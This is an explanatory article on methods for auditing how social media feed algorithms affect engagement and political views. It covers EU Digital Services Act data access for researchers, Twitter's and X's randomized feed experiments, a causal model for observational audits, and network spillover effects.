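The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, is making the kind of comparison that failed on Twitter easier to do. According to a summary by the European Parliament, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38). They must also give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator (Article 40). A researcher could therefore request records of people who kept a personalized feed and people who switched to the alternative, and compare the two groups, but this method got the direction of the effect wrong for Twitter's timeline.

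### What researchers can ask for

Researchers may be able to get better data under the same article. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, sets out the procedure. It lists examples of data they can request, including engagement histories, the data behind personalized recommendations and, for features not yet launched, "the results of A/B tests". According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator, researchers may request any type of data if they meet the Act's conditions. So they could also request data on an experiment that continued after launch, and user-level records that show who was in which group.

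The conditions are fairly strict. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to mental well-being, and the data must be necessary for it. Time spent on a site is not a listed risk, so a study like the one at Twitter would have to connect it to one that is. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, and Coimisiún na Meán warns that disclosing them is not enough. Milli, Belli and Hardt, who all worked for Twitter in some capacity, would probably not have qualified.

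Article 40 and the delegated act deal with access to data and give researchers no way to have a new experiment run. A platform can object that the data do not exist or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, although the European Commission does not accept commercial considerations as an automatic reason to refuse.

Even if a platform has run an experiment, outsiders need to know about it before they can ask for the data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* describes a "data standoff", in which researchers must specify the data they want but may find that hard to do in advance. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, so it would make sense for an auditor to begin by asking which experiments a platform has run on the feature. Once a researcher applies for data, the regulator normally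 has 80 working days to decide.

### Less data about people who opt out

European privacy rules may make a comparison of self-selected users harder to correct. On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). Under the guidelines, platforms should present the feed options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling and honor their choice. While someone uses the non-profiling option, the platform should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile them. In a factsheet on the earlier draft, the EDPB (2025) added that people should see both options on equal terms when they first use the service.

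The guidelines have no section on access for researchers, so we can only infer what they mean for audits. Auditors will probably have less behavioral data on people who opt out, and they need it most for these people because adjustment uses them to stand in for everyone else. In one of the Facebook studies, records of past behavior improved the estimates most, but someone who picks the non-profiling feed on the first day may never build up such a record. Platforms can presumably still log some activity for other purposes, such as security, but those logs may not contain what an auditor needs.

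However, equal presentation might also reduce the bias. On Twitter, people had to find a setting, which heavy users were probably more likely to do. If everyone faces the choice on first use, those who decline profiling may be more typical, and the algorithm will not yet have influenced them. Their reasons for declining could still be related to how much they use the site. If platforms showed the two options in random order and the order swayed some people's choices, an auditor could use the order as an instrumental variable, though this would estimate the effect only for the people whom the order swayed.

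### Using the platform's own experiment

If a company has already run a suitable experiment, the simplest solution is to use it. Huszár and colleagues did this with Twitter's long-running timeline experiment, which began in June 2016. Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group that kept the chronological timeline and 4% to a treatment group that got the algorithmic one. It assigned new accounts the same way when people created them. To keep self-selection out of the comparison, the researchers counted everyone in the treatment group as treated, even people who switched the algorithm off.

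They wanted to know how much the algorithm extended the reach of political tweets:

amplification = (share of treatment group reached / share of control group reached) − 1

For example, if a party's tweets reach 10% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group, the amplification is 100%. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party between April and August 2020. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the seventh country, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

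A comparison of self-selected users would probably have underestimated the amplification. If people who choose the chronological timeline are heavy users, they see more tweets, including politicians' tweets, which makes the denominator of the amplification ratio too large. The ranking of the parties might still have been correct, because heavy use could increase the reach of both by the same factor. But nobody could have checked that without a control group.

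The main drawback of this approach is that it depends on the company. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter, and 1% of its users had to go without the algorithmic timeline for years, even if they wanted it. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm changed during the experiment, partly because of it.

### Paying users to switch feeds

Outsiders can run their own experiment if users agree to take part. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Participants received $2.50 for using the assigned feed and completing a final survey, which 4,965 of them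 did. This design also answers much of the criticism about consent, since everyone had agreed to take part and both feeds were available to any user.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure separately what happens when people switch the algorithm on and when they switch it off. In each case, the comparison is with people who started on the same feed and whom the lottery left there. The effects are in standard deviations:

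| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects of switching it off are. An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is modest. In percentages, 82% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

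In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on the algorithm increased engagement on X. But the people who had opted out of it beforehand, and so saw the chronological feed, already used X more often than the others, scoring 5.04 against 4.85 on a frequency scale. Comparing the two groups without an experiment could therefore have wrongly suggested that the algorithm makes people use X less. The Twitter study found the same reversal of sign for Twitter's timeline, although Milli and colleagues measured minutes on the timeline and Gauthier and colleagues used survey answers.

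The experiment also gave the algorithmic feed to people who had opted out of it, which Twitter's experiment could not do. One explanation for the reversed sign was that these people use the site more because they have escaped a feed they dislike. In that case, putting them back on the algorithmic feed should have reduced their engagement, but engagement rose on average. This favors the other explanation, that people who opt out are heavy users anyway. Horta Ribeiro's proposal to match users on past activity relies on that explanation, so it looks more promising too.

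This evidence is not conclusive. The participants had agreed to let someone else choose their feed, so people who strongly dislike the algorithm may have stayed out of the study. Participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%). X in 2023 was also a different product from the Twitter that Milli and colleagues studied.

The second lesson is that people who switch an algorithm off differ from people who never had it. Participants who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Such choices also affect the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end, these participants' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who had long used the algorithm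 kept following the accounts they had found through it after they switched it off.

For some outcomes, this could make a comparison of self-selected users misleading even without confounding. If an algorithm permanently moved everyone's opinions by five points and a random tenth of users later switched it off, the two groups would have the same opinions, so the algorithm would appear to have no effect. Adjustment could not fix this, because the groups would have no differences to adjust for. The exclusion restriction would also fail, but that would only raise the experimental estimate to 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6 points.

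Gauthier and colleagues think lasting changes in whom people follow help explain why switching off the algorithmic feed did so little. They acknowledge that people who had chosen different feeds may also differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. They randomly assigned who changed feeds, but not which feed people started with, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

Such a study is affordable. Payments to participants come to less than $20,000 at the published rates, though YouGov's fees and the researchers' time would add to that. Its disadvantages are the small sample and limited information about what participants did. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in engagement runs from 0.03 to 0.25, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. About 85% of participants reported sticking to their feed always or most of the time, but the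 researchers could check this directly only for the minority who installed a browser extension. The approach also works only for features that users can switch on and off.

### Doing without an experiment

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner looked for conditions under which an auditor would not need a lottery at all. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, they model how a platform and its users respond to each other over time. In their example of a video site, xₜ is how much a user watches of each type of video in week t, and uₜ is how many videos of each type the platform recommends:

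xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

A person's viewing depends on last week's viewing (f), last week's recommendations (g) and a random shock (ξ), such as a news event. The recommendations depend on what the person has just watched (h) and on the previous recommendations (r). The auditor wants to learn g, the effect of recommendations on viewing.

Recommendations depend on past behavior, so two people with identical histories may get identical recommendations, which leaves the auditor nothing to compare. But in this model, the auditor has to hold only last week's viewing constant. Suppose two people each watched five hours of football last week, but one had watched ten hours the week before. The platform may still be recommending more football to that person, because its recommendations adjust gradually. If that person then watches more football this week, the auditor using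 this model attributes the difference to the recommendations.

This works under the following assumptions:

- The shocks are independent from week to week, and two weeks in a row have shocks that could produce any level of viewing.
- The platform responds to changes in viewing, and those changes can lead it to any mix of recommendations.
- Nothing from before last week matters, except through last week's viewing and recommendations.
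- The effects of past viewing and of recommendations add up, so a recommendation has the same effect on a football fan as on someone who rarely watches it.

An auditor would need detailed records of what each person watched and what the platform recommended to them. The auditor would also have to know which data the algorithm uses and how quickly it reacts, in order to justify the assumptions about the platform. Researchers can ask for much of this under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

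The assumptions about people are harder to justify. In the example, the person who watched ten hours may be a keener fan who had a busy week, and would return to football whatever the platform recommended. The shocks would then not be independent, and the auditor would mistake a lasting preference for the effect of recommendations. So the method still has trouble with preferences that the records do not capture.

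In one test with a simulated recommendation system, the estimate was 4.74 on a five-point rating scale and the true value was 4.76. The small error was encouraging because the simulated users remembered their last three recommendations, while the adjustment accounted for only one previous step. The estimate was further off with a version of the system that did not keep learning. The paper does not test the method against a randomized experiment on a real platform, the test that the simpler methods failed at Twitter.

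The method also estimates only how people respond to different recommendations while personalization is on. It doesn't show what would happen if they switched it off, because the platform would then no longer be responding to their behavior.

### What a lottery between individuals leaves out

Most experiments on platforms show what happens when one person's feed changes and nearly everyone else's stays the same. A regulator may want to know what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Let T(a, b) be the time a person spends on the site when their own feed is a and everyone else's is b, with 1 for algorithmic and 0 for chronological. The total effect of the algorithm then has two parts:

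T(1, 1) − T(0, 0) = [T(1, 1) − T(0, 1)] + [T(0, 1) − T(0, 0)]

An experiment like Twitter's roughly measures the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of other people's algorithmic feeds on someone who has a chronological one. For example, a person in the control group may see a tweet because a friend found it through the algorithm and shared it. Huszár and colleagues expected such effects to make their two groups more alike, which would make their estimates too low.

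These indirect effects can be larger than the direct one. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) cite a Facebook experiment that let people share that they had voted. It led to about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through the participants' friends.

One remedy is to randomize whole groups of connected people, so that most of a person's friends have the same feed. This requires a map of the network, which auditors usually can't get without the platform's cooperation. The results are also less precise because there are fewer groups than people. Comparing users who chose whether to have the feature doesn't solve the problem, because they too are connected mostly to people who have it. For the same reason, indirect effects are unlikely to explain why the two methods disagreed at Twitter.

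Experiments that switch an algorithm off for a few weeks can also miss effects that built up over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but this would not mean that the app had taught them nothing. During the 2020 US election, an experiment on Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the asymmetry in the X experiment illustrates the problem very well. Gauthier and colleagues are less firm about this and allow for differences between the two groups of users.

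Twitter's long-running experiment is better suited to finding slow effects, because its control group had never had the algorithmic timeline. By the summer of 2020, some of those users had gone without it for four years. Comparing the control and treatment groups could reveal differences that had built up over that time, such as in whom people followed. But Twitter kept changing the algorithm, so the comparison could not show which version had caused those differences.
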